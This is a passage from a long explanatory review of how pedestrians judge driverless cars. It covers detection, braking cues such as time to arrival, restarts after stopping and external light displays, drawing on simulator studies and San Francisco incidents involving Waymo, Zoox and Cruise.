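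In its reply, Waymo did not suggest that its cars had failed to detect him. It said they consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, along with the speed and closeness of other vehicles, and that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. Waymo acknowledged that its cars could improve, but did not admit breaking any law.

On that account, Fowler made the car less likely to yield by stepping out and stopping to see whether it would, because software that looks for forward motion rates a person who has stopped as less likely to cross. The car could then drive past while he waited for a sign from it. A cautious newcomer is likely to do the same, and so may be the pedestrian for whom the car is least likely to stop. Fowler found that he could make a car stop by darting into the road, but it would be dangerous for pedestrians to learn to cross that way.

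Fowler argued that Waymo's predictions should not override California's law, which he said requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the cars should stop, and said that if they did so conspicuously, other drivers might follow. Waymo's approach has some merit, because a car that stopped for everyone who lingered near a kerb would block the street, and one that stopped while traffic in the next lane kept going could draw a pedestrian into the path of another vehicle. For a newcomer, though, a rule that the car stops whenever someone has a foot on the crosswalk is much easier to learn, because she has no way to check what the software predicts about her.

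The test involved one man and, as far as the accounts show, one crosswalk. He did not count how often human drivers stopped for him there. He also had no access to the cars' records, so he couldn't tell whether a car that drove on had predicted that he would wait or had decided not to yield for some other reason. Friends of his said the cars were too careful on quiet streets, and others found them too aggressive around schools. Waymo has updated its software since, so the three-in-ten figure is weak evidence of how its cars behave in late 2026.

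### A fallen child

On 28 August 2026 a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street with her father in Noe Valley, San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, retells the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s report. The father saw a Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign begin to move into the junction just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believed she could easily have been killed. Waymo disputes his account, saying the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it and its sensors had detected them both.

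The two sides disagree about when the car stopped, but not about whether it had detected the pedestrians. The father said that the car appeared to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians. He did not wait to find out whether it would stop. He had just seen it move towards his daughter, and even at walking pace a car covers four metres in about three seconds. Knowing that it had detected her was not enough, because he also needed to know that it would stop.

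His fear was reasonable, because a parent in the road can't know which faults a particular car has. The Zoox recall also concerned someone on the ground near a car about to set off, although that fault was in another company's cars and affected only people lying right beside them.

### Showing pedestrians the car's confidence

One possible remedy is to show pedestrians what the car's software has recognised. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty on Display* that screens inside Waymo's cars and Teslas already show passengers whether the software has recognised an object as a dog, for example, or only as an unidentified dot. They tested a version for pedestrians on 26 people aged 18 to 34 in Sydney.

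Participants wore a headset and stood beside a simulated two-lane street at night, with no marked crossing. A driverless car came from the right, began braking 35 metres away, stopped and then projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. Each participant saw four versions, with no explanation of the designs beforehand. In two of them, the car braked smoothly and a screen on its front read "Pedestrian Detected", with a confidence figure of either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car had no screen and its movement was meant to convey the confidence. It braked, sped up and braked again, gently for high confidence and abruptly for low.

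Participants felt safer and trusted the car more with the screen than with the uneven braking, and more when the car's confidence was high than when it was low. In interviews, twelve people said that information about the car's uncertainty made them feel safer, and ten said it made them feel less safe. One would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another found even 95% too low. A third said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross." Four people thought the percentage was the battery level.

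The results don't show that a confidence figure helps people judge a car. No version had the words without a number, or smooth braking without a screen, so the higher ratings may be due to the words or the smoother stop. Participants rated their impressions on questionnaires, and the car yielded every time, whether the figure was 20% or 90%, so the study did not test whether the figure helped them tell a car that would stop from one that would not.

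It is also unclear what such a figure measures. Luo and colleagues intended it to cover both detecting the pedestrian and predicting that she would cross, and they displayed it with the car's yielding signal. Seven participants took it as a general level of certainty and six as the accuracy of detection. If 90% were the chance that the car would stop, someone who crossed in front of ten such cars could expect one of them to keep going. On that reading, software safe enough for public roads would have to show a figure so close to 100% that it would hardly ever change.

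A low predicted probability that the pedestrian will cross would be normal and harmless, and a display could help most in this case. If the car in Fowler's crosswalk had shown that it had detected him but predicted he was unlikely to cross, he would have known why it wasn't slowing and could have waited or made his intention clearer. One of Luo's participants similarly said that a car's uncertainty would be a reason to adjust one's own actions.

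Such a display could help a pedestrian tell whether a car has missed her or expects her to wait. It would not make the car yield, and she would still have no information for most of its approach, because she could read the display only when the car was fairly close. Some participants found the screen harder to read as the car drew nearer and they saw it at a sharper angle. If several people were at the kerb, they could not tell which of them "Pedestrian Detected" referred to. The worst case is a car that has not detected her at all. It would have no confidence figure to show for her, so its screen would be blank, and a newcomer would not know whether that was a warning, a broken display or a car without one.

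### Testing the judgement

None of this research compared what pedestrians believed the car had detected with what it had actually detected. Nordhoff and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts, Fowler could observe only the car's behaviour, and Luo's simulated car detected the pedestrian every time. An assessor with access to a car's records, or with a simulator, could make the comparison. The assessor would pause the car's approach at 100, 60 and then 30 metres, and each time ask the pedestrian three separate questions: whether the car has detected her, whether it predicts that she will cross, and whether it will stop. The assessor should also ask how sure she is.

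The set should include approaches in which the car detects the pedestrian but does not yield and, only in simulation, some in which it never detects her. If she gives the same answer to all three questions every time, she is treating them as one question. The dangerous mistake is to assume that the car will stop if it has detected her. If she answers that she can't tell until the car slows, she is right about most approaches, and the assessor can then ask what she would do in the meantime.

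## Whether the car is stopping

A pedestrian can see a car slow down, though not whether it has detected her. The slowing isn't easy to see, because a car coming almost straight at her hardly moves across her field of view. It mostly looks bigger, and she has to judge from the way it grows whether it will stop before it reaches her.

### What braking looks like from the kerb

Time to arrival, which researchers write as τ (the Greek letter tau), is the time a car would take to reach the pedestrian if it kept its present speed. It equals the car's distance divided by its speed, so a car 40 metres away travelling at 13.4 metres a second (30 miles an hour) has a τ of 3.0 seconds. The pedestrian can judge τ without knowing the distance or the speed. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), drawing on a 1976 theory, explain in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’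 crossing decisions* that τ is roughly the angle the car takes up in her view divided by the rate at which that angle grows. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the angle is about 2.6 degrees at 40 metres and grows by about 0.86 degrees a second, which again gives 3.0 seconds.

Braking changes how fast τ falls. The symbol for this rate of change is τ̇ ("tau-dot"). Suppose the car is at distance Z with speed v, and its speed drops by D every second. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed at the rate D, so differentiating Z / v gives:

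τ̇ = (Z × D − v²) / v² = −1 + (Z × D) / v²

At a steady speed, D is zero and τ̇ is −1, because the time to arrival falls by one second every second. Braking raises τ̇ towards zero.

A car that brakes steadily travels v² / 2D before it stops. Its present braking is enough to stop short of the pedestrian if that distance is no greater than Z, which means that (Z × D) / v² is at least 0.5. This is the same as τ̇ being at least −0.5, so that the time to arrival falls by no more than half a second per second. If τ̇ is lower, the car may still stop in time by braking harder later.

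Compare two cars that approach at 13.4 metres a second and stop just in front of the pedestrian, one braking from 40 metres and the other from 25:

| | Brakes from 40 m | Brakes from 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration needed | 2.2 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| τ̇ before braking | −1 | −1 |
| τ̇ during braking | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Speed at 25 m | 10.6 m/s | 13.4 m/s |
| Time from the 40 m mark to a standstill | 6.0 s | 4.9 s |

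Both cars stop, and τ̇ is the same for both once they are braking. But for 1.1 seconds, as it goes from 40 metres away to 25, the late-braking car moves exactly like a car that is not going to stop. At 25 metres it is only 1.9 seconds away at its current speed, which is too close for most people to start crossing a lane, so the pedestrian has probably already decided that it isn't yielding. She also needs some time to notice the braking after it begins.

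### Early braking, late braking and low speed

Tian and colleagues tested this on 30 adults in a projection-room simulator at the University of Leeds. A car with nobody inside approached along a one-lane road with no marked crossing. It started 3 or 6 seconds away, at 25, 40 or 55 kilometres an hour, and either braked from the start, held its speed for a while and then braked harder, or never slowed down. The braking cars all stopped 2.5 metres from the participant. When the car started 6 seconds away at 55 kilometres an hour, for example, the early-braking car began to slow 92 metres away, at 1.3 metres per second squared, and the late-braking car began about 40 metres away, at 3.1 metres per second squared.

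In the first task, participants crossed whenever they wished. When the car started 6 seconds away, many set off almost at once, before they could have seen any braking. They did so on 118 of 180 occasions with the early-braking car, 108 with the late-braking car and 105 with the car that never slowed, differences small enough to be due to chance. They were judging the gap and ignoring what the car would do next. Still, they had about 0.9 seconds more to spare when the car was already braking.

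Pedestrians who did not cross at the first opportunity tended to stay on the kerb until the car had stopped completely if it braked late, but more of them set off while it was still rolling if it braked early. On average, the early-braking car was about 0.8 metres further away than the late-braking one when they started to cross.

Tian and colleagues describe this as earlier crossing, but they measured how far away the car was, not how long people waited. From the 6-second start, the early-braking cars took 11.3 to 11.7 seconds to stop, and the late-braking ones took 7.9 to 8.3. Someone who stepped out just before an early-braking car stopped could therefore have waited longer than someone who let a late-braking car stop first. Early braking made people more willing to trust a moving car, but it may not have got them across the road sooner.

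In the second task, the same participants watched clips of the approaches, cut off at four points, and said whether the car was stopping for them or passing. They recognised yielding better when the car braked early, even though the researchers had cut the clips so that τ̇ was about the same for early and late braking. The likely reason is that participants watched the early-braking car for longer. At the third cut-off in the 6-second approaches, they had watched it for about 9 seconds, compared with about 6.5 seconds for the late-braking car.

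Tian and colleagues tested τ̇ as a cue and found that the higher it was, the more often people said that the car was stopping. They caution that this doesn't show that τ̇ is the only or the main cue people use. In the clips, τ̇ also rose as the car came nearer and as people watched for longer, so the experiment can't fully separate its effect from those of distance and viewing time.

The most worrying result is that participants often thought a car was giving way when it never slowed. When such a car started 6 seconds away at 25 kilometres an hour, nearly 90% made this mistake after the first clip, which lasted 1.4 seconds. When it started 3 seconds away, 65% did. The mistake became rarer as the car came closer, and hardly anyone stepped out in front of the car that started 3 seconds away, so participants did not trust their judgement enough to act on it in so short a gap. But in a longer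 gap, a pedestrian who thinks a car is giving way because it is slow has no protection if it keeps going.

### What people expect before they see any braking

Tzigieras (2025), who helped design that experiment, tried to explain these mistakes in his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*. He combined each answer with the participant's confidence in it to get a belief between 0% (certainly not stopping) and 100% (certainly stopping). He then compared the average beliefs with the predictions of several mathematical models.

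For his first model, he assumed that people judge only from braking. The model predicted the beliefs better from τ̇ than from deceleration. Its rank correlation with the participants' average beliefs was 0.88 with τ̇ and 0.70 with deceleration, and its typical error was 20 and 33 percentage points respectively. But it could not explain why people trusted slow cars. A car at a steady speed has a τ̇ of −1 whether it is doing 25 or 55 kilometres an hour, so the model predicted the same beliefs for both speeds.

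Tzigieras therefore added expectation in a second model, where the pedestrian assumes that the driver, human or computer, will do whatever suits the driver best. Keeping up speed counts in favour of driving on, the discomfort of braking counts against stopping, and a fixed bonus for politeness counts in favour of stopping. A slow, distant car can stop by braking gently. From 6 seconds away at 25 kilometres an hour, it needs to brake at only about 0.6 metres per second squared, whereas a car 3 seconds away at 55 kilometres an hour needs about 2.7. A pedestrian who reasons like this will expect the slow car to yield even before it starts to slow down.

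The two models combined matched the average beliefs almost perfectly. Tzigieras concludes that people rely mainly on expectation while the car is far away and on observed braking as it comes near. The combined model has twelve adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier to achieve, but it also predicted the beliefs of a second group of 30 people, including their judgements of manoeuvres that the first group had not seen. People's initial expectations are less certain, because the experiments did not measure beliefs before the first clip and Tzigieras inferred them from the model.

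Those expectations seem to adjust quickly. In the first experiment, only a third of the clips showed cars that didn't stop, and the fitted model included a bias towards believing that the car would stop. In the second, half the clips showed cars that didn't stop, and the bias was weaker. The first group may therefore have trusted the slow car partly because most of the cars they saw did yield. People might be less trusting outside a simulator, where drivers often don't yield.

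Someone who has never met a driverless car probably judges a distant one by what she expects of human drivers. She may then mistake slowness for courtesy when the car is slow for another reason, such as looking for a place to pick up a passenger. If she believes that computers always give way, she will expect it to stop whatever its speed. If she has no idea what to expect, she has to wait until she can see it brake. Tzigieras cites other work suggesting that unfamiliarity makes people more cautious at first, but he did not compare newcomers with people who knew the cars. If his account is right, late braking is a bigger problem for newcomers than for people used to the cars, because newcomers have less to judge the car by before it brakes.

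### Driving style and traffic signals

People who don't know what to expect from driverless cars still have expectations about roads. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, tested driving style and traffic signals together. Thirty people, 28 of them students, wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They had to carry numbered balls across a simulated two-lane, one-way street, a task that hid the researchers' interest in how they crossed. The cars were empty and approached at 15.6 metres a second (35 miles an hour). Each participant encountered three driving styles, both with and without a traffic signal at the crossing.

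| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car reacts to a pedestrian | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| Speed if she is waiting at the kerb | 4 m/s | 7 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
| Hardest braking | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Distance from her when stopped | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |

People trusted the cars less when they thought the driving was aggressive, and more when there was a traffic signal. With a signal, they trusted the cars about as much however the cars drove, presumably because they expected a computer to obey a red light. Participants rated both their trust and the cars' aggressiveness in the same questionnaire, so part of the link between the two may exist only because people who disliked the cars rated them badly on every question.

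The settings also changed together, so the study doesn't show whether people minded the late reaction, the harder braking or the closer stop. The aggressive car was hardly realistic either, because a car travelling at 15.6 metres a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres to stop, and this one reacted at only 10. Yet Jayaraman and colleagues report that the cars always stopped for someone in the road, so the simulation must have departed from the published settings at times. The aggressive car did not slow for a person waiting at the kerb, who could find out whether it would stop only by stepping into its lane.

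Where trust was higher, participants entered a car's lane when the car was closer, spent more time crossing without the right of way, and in some conditions looked at the cars less as they crossed. The researchers warn that such trust can become over-trust. But the shorter distances don't necessarily mean that people were bolder. The researchers analysed the average trust in each condition, and it was highest where signals or defensive driving made cars slow down or stop near the crossing. Someone who walks past a stationary car 3 metres away is closer to it than someone who crosses well ahead of a moving car, but much safer. People also waited longer where trust was higher, perhaps only because they were waiting for the signal to change.

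### Who has the right of way

At a crossing without a signal, road markings may lead a pedestrian to expect a car to stop. Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, placed 38 people beside a crossroads in the Leeds simulator, at a zebra crossing in half the trials and at an unmarked spot in the rest. In every trial, a car came from the right or from the road opposite, slowed from 25 miles an hour and stopped at a white line before the junction, 8 or 9 metres from the participant. Sometimes it then crept forward for four seconds at 1.5 or 3 miles an hour and stopped again to let them cross. In other trials it immediately pulled away across their path.

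The braking before the line therefore revealed nothing about whether the car would give way to her. It was the same in both cases, at about 3.7 metres per second squared. (The paper gives 8.33, which is 25 miles an hour divided by three seconds without converting the units.)

When the car yielded, participants started to cross after 6.1 seconds on average with a zebra crossing and 8.9 seconds without one. With a zebra crossing, they were also more likely to set off while the car was still slowing or creeping, rather than wait until it had stopped or gone past. These averages include trials in which the car had an external display.

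Even when the car did not yield, people were more likely to cross if there was a zebra. A third of the crossings at the zebra began while the car was slowing for the line, compared with 11% of crossings without a zebra. At the time, British drivers had to give way only once a pedestrian had stepped onto the zebra, and pedestrians were supposed to wait until traffic had stopped. In interviews with 31 of the participants, nine said they felt they had the right of way at a zebra, and twelve said they felt safer or more confident. Two said they were more hesitant, because drivers in Britain don't always give way at zebras.

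It is unclear how many of the people who stepped out thought that the car was yielding. Some may have reasoned that a car approaching a stop line has to stop and then needs time to get going again. At the acceleration used in the simulator, the car would take more than four seconds to reach the pedestrian from the line, which is enough for most adults to cross a single lane 3.6 metres wide. If so, they were right to go, even though the car was not going to wait for them. The same habit would be dangerous in front of a car slowing for a bend or a speed bump, which doesn't have to stop, or a car that has detected a pedestrian and predicts that she will wait.

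The creeping confused people too. Madigan and colleagues copied it from human drivers, who appear to use it to show that they are letting someone cross. Only three of the 31 interviewees mentioned it as an influence. It made two of them more likely to cross and made the third hesitate.

### What a designer can do

In their braking study, the Chemnitz researchers varied how the shuttle slowed down and how far from the pedestrian it stopped. According to the idw release, preliminary analyses show that both substantially influenced people's perceptions, which confirms outside a simulator that these choices matter. The release does not report which braking profile or stopping distance people preferred, so that has to come from the other evidence.

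The Leeds experiment is the most direct evidence for braking early, and both Tian and colleagues and Tzigieras recommend it. Tzigieras contrasts the result with an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, in which people recognised harder braking sooner but the timing of the braking made no difference. The two findings are compatible if people need both a noticeable change and enough time to watch it. A car that brakes as gently as possible from very far away gives pedestrians time but only a faint change to notice, and it spends its last seconds rolling slowly towards them. Braking early and noticeably is probably better than spreading the braking over the longest possible distance.

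A car that stops further back should be easier for a pedestrian to recognise as stopping, and the equation for τ̇ shows why. If a car brakes steadily and stops short of her, its time to arrival stops falling and begins to rise when the car is twice as far from her as it will be when it stops. A car that will stop 2.5 metres away reaches this point at 5 metres, and one that will stop 8 metres away reaches it at 16 metres. If both brake from 13.4 metres a second at 2.2 metres per second squared, the car that stops further back reaches this point about 1.2 seconds earlier in its braking.

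Stopping further back is the least tested of the recommendations. Jayaraman's defensive car stopped further back than the others, but it also did everything else more cautiously, so the effect of stopping distance can't be isolated. There must also be a limit, because a car that stops 20 metres away may seem to be stopping for something else.

Newcomers are most likely to misjudge a slow car that has not stopped. At first, most of the Leeds participants thought a car travelling at a steady 25 kilometres an hour was yielding, and Madigan's participants disagreed about what creeping meant. A car that is going to give way should come to a complete stop, and one that is going to drive on should not approach the crossing slowly. A car that rolls forward after stopping also looks as if it is about to set off again.

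An assessor can use clips like those in the Leeds experiment to test how well newcomers can tell whether a particular car is stopping. The assessor should pair each clip of the car yielding with one in which it starts at the same speed but doesn't yield. At least half of the clips should show the car not stopping for the pedestrian, including some in which it slows for a stop line or a bend, so that people can't do well by always answering "stopping". The assessor should then find the distance at which most newcomers can tell whether the car is yielding. If they can't tell until it is 10 metres away but need to decide when it is 30 metres away, they will either wait for it to stop or cross without knowing whether it will.

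## When a stopped car will move again

Once a car has stopped, a pedestrian can no longer use its movement to judge what it will do. Time to arrival cannot be calculated for a stationary car. She can see that she is safe now, but she needs to know whether she will stay safe for the three seconds or more that she is in front of the car.

### Why a stationary car can feel dangerous

Pedestrians can tell from a red light why a car has stopped and when its wait will end, but from a stop sign they can tell only why it has stopped. The Waymo car in Noe Valley had been waiting at a stop sign before it moved towards the fallen girl and her father, so its wait was not evidence that it would stay still for them. According to Maxwell, Waymo says it is still working on how its cars communicate their movements to pedestrians.

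A driverless car may also stop for no reason visible on the street. Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction who has studied such cars for years, wrote in The Conversation that they tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they encounter what seems to be a problem. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some with their hazard lights blinking and some in the middle of a junction (Fortune, 2025). A pedestrian who wanted to walk past one could not tell whether it would stay for five seconds or an hour. A commentator writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) speculated that the cars seem to need remote assistance. If so, when a car moves again may depend on someone the pedestrian can't see.

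A pedestrian can check whether a human driver is looking at his phone or watching the road with his hands on the wheel. In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps, using a Swedish parking garage. Twenty-four people crossed a lane to a parking meter and back, past a car that was sometimes stationary. A hidden driver always controlled the car from the right-hand seat. Another person sat on the left behind a dummy steering wheel and either sought eye contact or, when the car was supposedly driving itself, read a newspaper.

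Participants rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. The median was 5 beside the stationary car with an attentive "driver" and 4 beside the same car in its supposedly automated mode. One participant said of the second, "I could not figure out if it would accelerate or not," and added that looking at the driver had not helped. The car was standing still in both cases, so its driving style can't explain the difference. The "driver" reading a newspaper may explain it, because a person who ignores the road is unsettling in any car.

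### Two seconds to reach her, three to get clear

A car that accelerates steadily from rest at a rate *a* covers a distance *d* in a time of √(2*d* / *a*). If a car has stopped 3 metres short of a pedestrian's path and pulls away at 1.5 metres per second squared, it reaches the path in √(6 / 1.5), or 2.0 seconds. Walking at 1.2 metres a second, the pedestrian needs 2.9 seconds to clear a lane 3.5 metres wide.

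If the car starts just as she steps off the kerb, it reaches her path at 3 metres a second (11 kilometres an hour), 0.9 seconds before she is out of the lane. She is then 2.4 metres from the kerb and still in front of the car, because a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the lane covers the strip between 0.85 and 2.65 metres from the kerb. She would have cleared the lane in time if she had been 1.1 metres into it when the car started.

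A longer stopping distance or a warning before the restart gives her more time. The table shows how long she has between the first sign that the car is leaving, whether a warning or the movement itself, and its arrival at her path:

| Stopping distance | No warning | 1-second warning | 3-second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 5.0 s |
| 5 m | 2.6 s | 3.6 s | 5.6 s |
| 8 m | 3.3 s | 4.3 s | 6.3 s |

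Without a warning, the car would have to stop 6.4 metres back to give her 2.9 seconds. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs 4.4 seconds, so the car would have to stop more than 14 metres back. Each extra metre adds less time than the one before because the car is speeding up, whereas each second of warning adds a full second. A gentler start also helps. At 0.7 metres per second squared, the car would take 2.9 seconds to cover the original 3 metres.

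Unlike the distance, the warning gives its full benefit only to people who are already crossing when it begins, or who notice it and stay on the kerb. Someone who steps out just before it ends while looking at her phone has the same 2.0 seconds as before.

The calculation also assumes that the car keeps accelerating, which a working AV should not do with a person in front of it. One second after setting off, the car in the example has moved 0.75 metres and could stop within another 0.4 metres by braking at a comfortable rate. Most mistimed restarts should therefore frighten the pedestrian without injuring them. The exceptions have been serious, though. Carrier Management (2025) reports, from the company's account, that an electric scooter rider hit an unoccupied Zoox car in San Francisco on 8 May 2025 and fell beside it, and that the car then began to move but stopped again without touching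 the rider. The rider had minor injuries. The incident led to the Zoox recall, which covered 270 vehicles. The company's report to NHTSA describes the car as highly unlikely to lose track of a person beside it once it is in motion, so the fault mainly concerns cars that are stopped or setting off.

In 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her.

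### Stops that others cannot interpret

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a study by Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts testing self-driving cars. In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family steps out, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window, apologises and tells them it is a self-driving car.

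The family did what would have been sensible with a human driver. A driver who ignores a wave and waits for 11 seconds has nearly always decided to let people go, so the longer he waits, the safer it is to step out. A longer wait doesn't make it safer if the car's software is still calculating what the people will do. The family may even have stepped out just as the software finished, though a video filmed from inside the car can't show why it moved.

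*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) calls this pattern the halting problem. Other road users can't tell why the car has stopped or whether it is giving way, and it may start just as they do, which can leave both stuck. The researchers found similar trouble in six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. They also cite work on robots that freeze in crowds because their software cannot find a route that keeps far enough from everyone, which may partly explain stops that look arbitrary from outside.

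The same thing happens between cars. Brown says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that self-driving cars at American four-way junctions stop, take a very long time to decide, then sometimes set off at the same moment as another car and stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses, argues that "stopping is not always the safe option" and that a car should accelerate quickly when people make room for it.

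This advice is only partly right for a pedestrian. A car that decides sooner would spare her the 11 seconds of doubt, but one that also pulls away faster would leave her less time to react. At 2.5 metres per second squared, the car in the worked example would reach her path in 1.5 seconds. A car that decided quickly but started gently would avoid both problems.

These video studies can't show how common such stops are. Enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, the researchers looked for moments that went wrong, and the software has changed since 2023. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still describes the cars freezing at minor obstacles, and some of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees had seen cars stop and resume abruptly. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests newer software has not removed the problem.

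### A test with a real automated car

In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), an automated Lincoln with a safety driver at the wheel stood at an imaginary crosswalk on a Canadian test track for 20 seconds and then drove off. Instead of crossing, participants had to stay at least 3 metres from the car's lane and hold out their right arm for as long as they were willing to cross. When they were no longer willing, they bent the arm to point upwards, and a researcher in the car pressed a button to record the moment.

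In some trials the car had no lights to communicate with. In others, a strip of turquoise lights showed that it was at rest. After 10 seconds, this changed either to steady amber or to a blinking pattern to warn that the car was about to leave. Fourteen people completed this part of the experiment:

| Warning from the 10-second mark | Average time at which people stopped being willing to cross | Time left before the car moved |
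|---|---|---|
| None | 18.84 s | 1.2 s |
| Steady amber | 14.79 s | 5.2 s |
| Blinking | 15.76 s | 4.2 s |

The 1.2-second average in the first row is misleading because it combines two groups. Four participants anticipated that the car would move and stopped being willing to cross before it did. Most of the others were still willing until it set off, which left them no margin. If they had stepped out at that moment, they would have been in the same position as the pedestrian in the worked example.

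Both warnings clearly worked, although the statistical test seems to have treated repeated answers from the same 14 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In interviews, some participants said they could tell from the sudden change of light that the car was about to do something different. Others said the lights were just easier to see from close by. The lights had no significant effect on willingness to cross in front of a car that was still approaching.

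On average, people changed their minds 4.8 seconds after the amber light came on and 5.8 seconds after the blinking one. Those who understood the warning may have reacted faster, because anyone who ignored it until the car moved would have raised the average. Still, a warning of one or three seconds, as in the earlier table, would have ended before the average participant reacted. It would protect people already in the road but would not reliably keep others on the kerb.

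Before the trials, about half of the participants rode around the track in the car. When it later approached them, the nine who had ridden were willing to cross at smaller distances from it than the ten who had not, whether or not it showed a light. The ride accounted for only about 5% of the variation in distance. It is more worrying that those who had ridden misunderstood the amber light, which was also supposed to warn people that an approaching car would not stop. They assumed that amber, like turquoise, meant that the car had detected them and would stop, while those who had not ridden understood the warning.

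Chen and colleagues therefore advise against using a steady light to deter people from crossing, even though steady amber worked at least as well as blinking when the car was stationary. Their caution makes sense, since a rider who made the same mistake in front of a stopped car would take the warning that it was about to move as a sign that it would wait. But so few people took part, and the researchers don't explain how they chose the riders, so the difference might also reflect who was chosen.

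Because nobody crossed, the experiment can't show what someone does when the light changes while she is in the lane. She might hurry, turn back or stop, which would be the worst of the three. Participants with an arm in the air and no car to avoid also had little reason to be careful. They watched the car because that was their task, whereas only about a quarter of the pedestrians the same team later observed on a campus road looked at the car. The car also left after exactly 20 seconds every time. Participants could have learned this, but they did no better in a second run than in the first.

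### A signal that the car is about to start

The Swedish researchers built a similar warning into their display, AVIP (automated vehicle interaction principle), a metre-long strip of lights at the top of the windscreen. The whole strip was lit when the car was giving way, and the light shrank towards the middle when the car was about to start. Habibovic and colleagues wanted the display to show only what the car would do, and not to tell pedestrians to cross, because the car might not detect a danger from another vehicle.

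A strip that signals when a car is about to start was first tested on nine people beside a street at a Gothenburg university. Eight noticed the strip but could not work out what it was for. After an explanation and one demonstration, all nine recognised the signal, with a median confidence of 5 out of 5. The signal is therefore easy to learn, but pedestrians new to these cars will not have had it explained to them.

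An untrained pedestrian might even take the Swedish signal as a sign to cross. Chen and colleagues showed 17 people a shrinking light without explaining it, and most responded that they would cross. Most treated it as a reason to wait only after training. That light was not identical to the Swedish signal, so the result doesn't prove that the Swedish signal would fail, but a departure warning that some newcomers take as a sign to cross is more dangerous than no warning.

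In the garage experiment, the display raised the median safety rating beside a stationary automated car from 4 to 5, the same as for the attentive driver. The improvement came from the light showing that the car was giving way, which stayed on while people crossed. The researchers switched on the start signal only after the pedestrian had reached the parking meter and left the car's path. Nobody has yet rated or reacted to this signal while standing in front of the car.

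### Human drivers roll forward too

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo explained that the assertiveness it aims for helps its cars blend in and be more predictable. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. He was startled, and guessed that the company had made the software more aggressive.

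Drivers do this every day, and most pedestrians put up with it. But Matsui and Oikawa, two Japanese road-safety researchers, note that vehicles setting off from a standstill can cause fatal accidents involving pedestrians. A driver who has looked away, or who can't see a small child below the bonnet, is a hazard, and a car with sensors on every side should do better in most cases. An AV's restart is therefore probably no more dangerous than a driver's, though none of these sources compares how often the two kinds of car hit people when they set off.

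A driverless car's restart may be harder to understand than a human driver's, even if the car copies the way a driver rolls forward. When a driver does this, a pedestrian can look to see whether he is watching her, and she can raise a hand to hold him back. When a driverless car does it, the movement suggests the same impatience, but she has no driver's face to check. The family in the video had already tried gesturing, and it didn't help.

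Seeing a driver reassures pedestrians only if the driver is paying attention, though. In the Leeds headset experiment, people felt safer crossing in front of a car with an empty driver's seat than in front of one whose driver was looking at a phone. It is harder to judge when a driverless car will move again than when an attentive driver will, but perhaps no harder than when a distracted driver will.

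Schreiber's case also shows a limit to the claim that assertive cars are more predictable. He had learned to expect the car to wait, but its software had changed. He was already past the car, so it was not going to hit him, but anyone following a few steps behind would have seen a stopped car and a man who had just crossed safely in front of it.

### Measuring the margin

An assessor can use the arm signal from the Canadian experiment with a simulator or with film of a stopped car. The stops should last from 2 to 30 seconds, in random order, so that participants can't learn when the car will leave. Some stops should have a visible reason, such as a stop sign, and others none.

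For each trial, the assessor records the last moment the person would have stepped out and calculates when the car would have reached her path. Her margin is the time between the two, minus the time she needs to cross the lane. With the figures from the worked example, someone who is willing to cross until the car moves has a margin of −0.9 seconds. If she had stopped being willing 5.2 seconds earlier, like the average participant who saw the amber light, her margin would be 4.3 seconds. The assessor should report how many people have a negative margin, because the average can be positive even when some people's margins are negative.

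Further trials should start the car or its warning when the pedestrian is already in the lane, and should be run only in simulation. If she decides at once, turning back is quicker than going on until she is halfway across. A car stopped 3 metres away takes two seconds to reach her, so a second spent working out what the light means uses half of that time.

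## Lights and displays that announce the car's intention

To replace a driver's nod or wave, carmakers and researchers have designed lights, symbols and written messages for the outside of driverless cars. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, cite reviews covering 22 such designs from industry and more than 70 from academic research, and note that researchers have not agreed on the best form.

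### Messages about the car and instructions to the pedestrian

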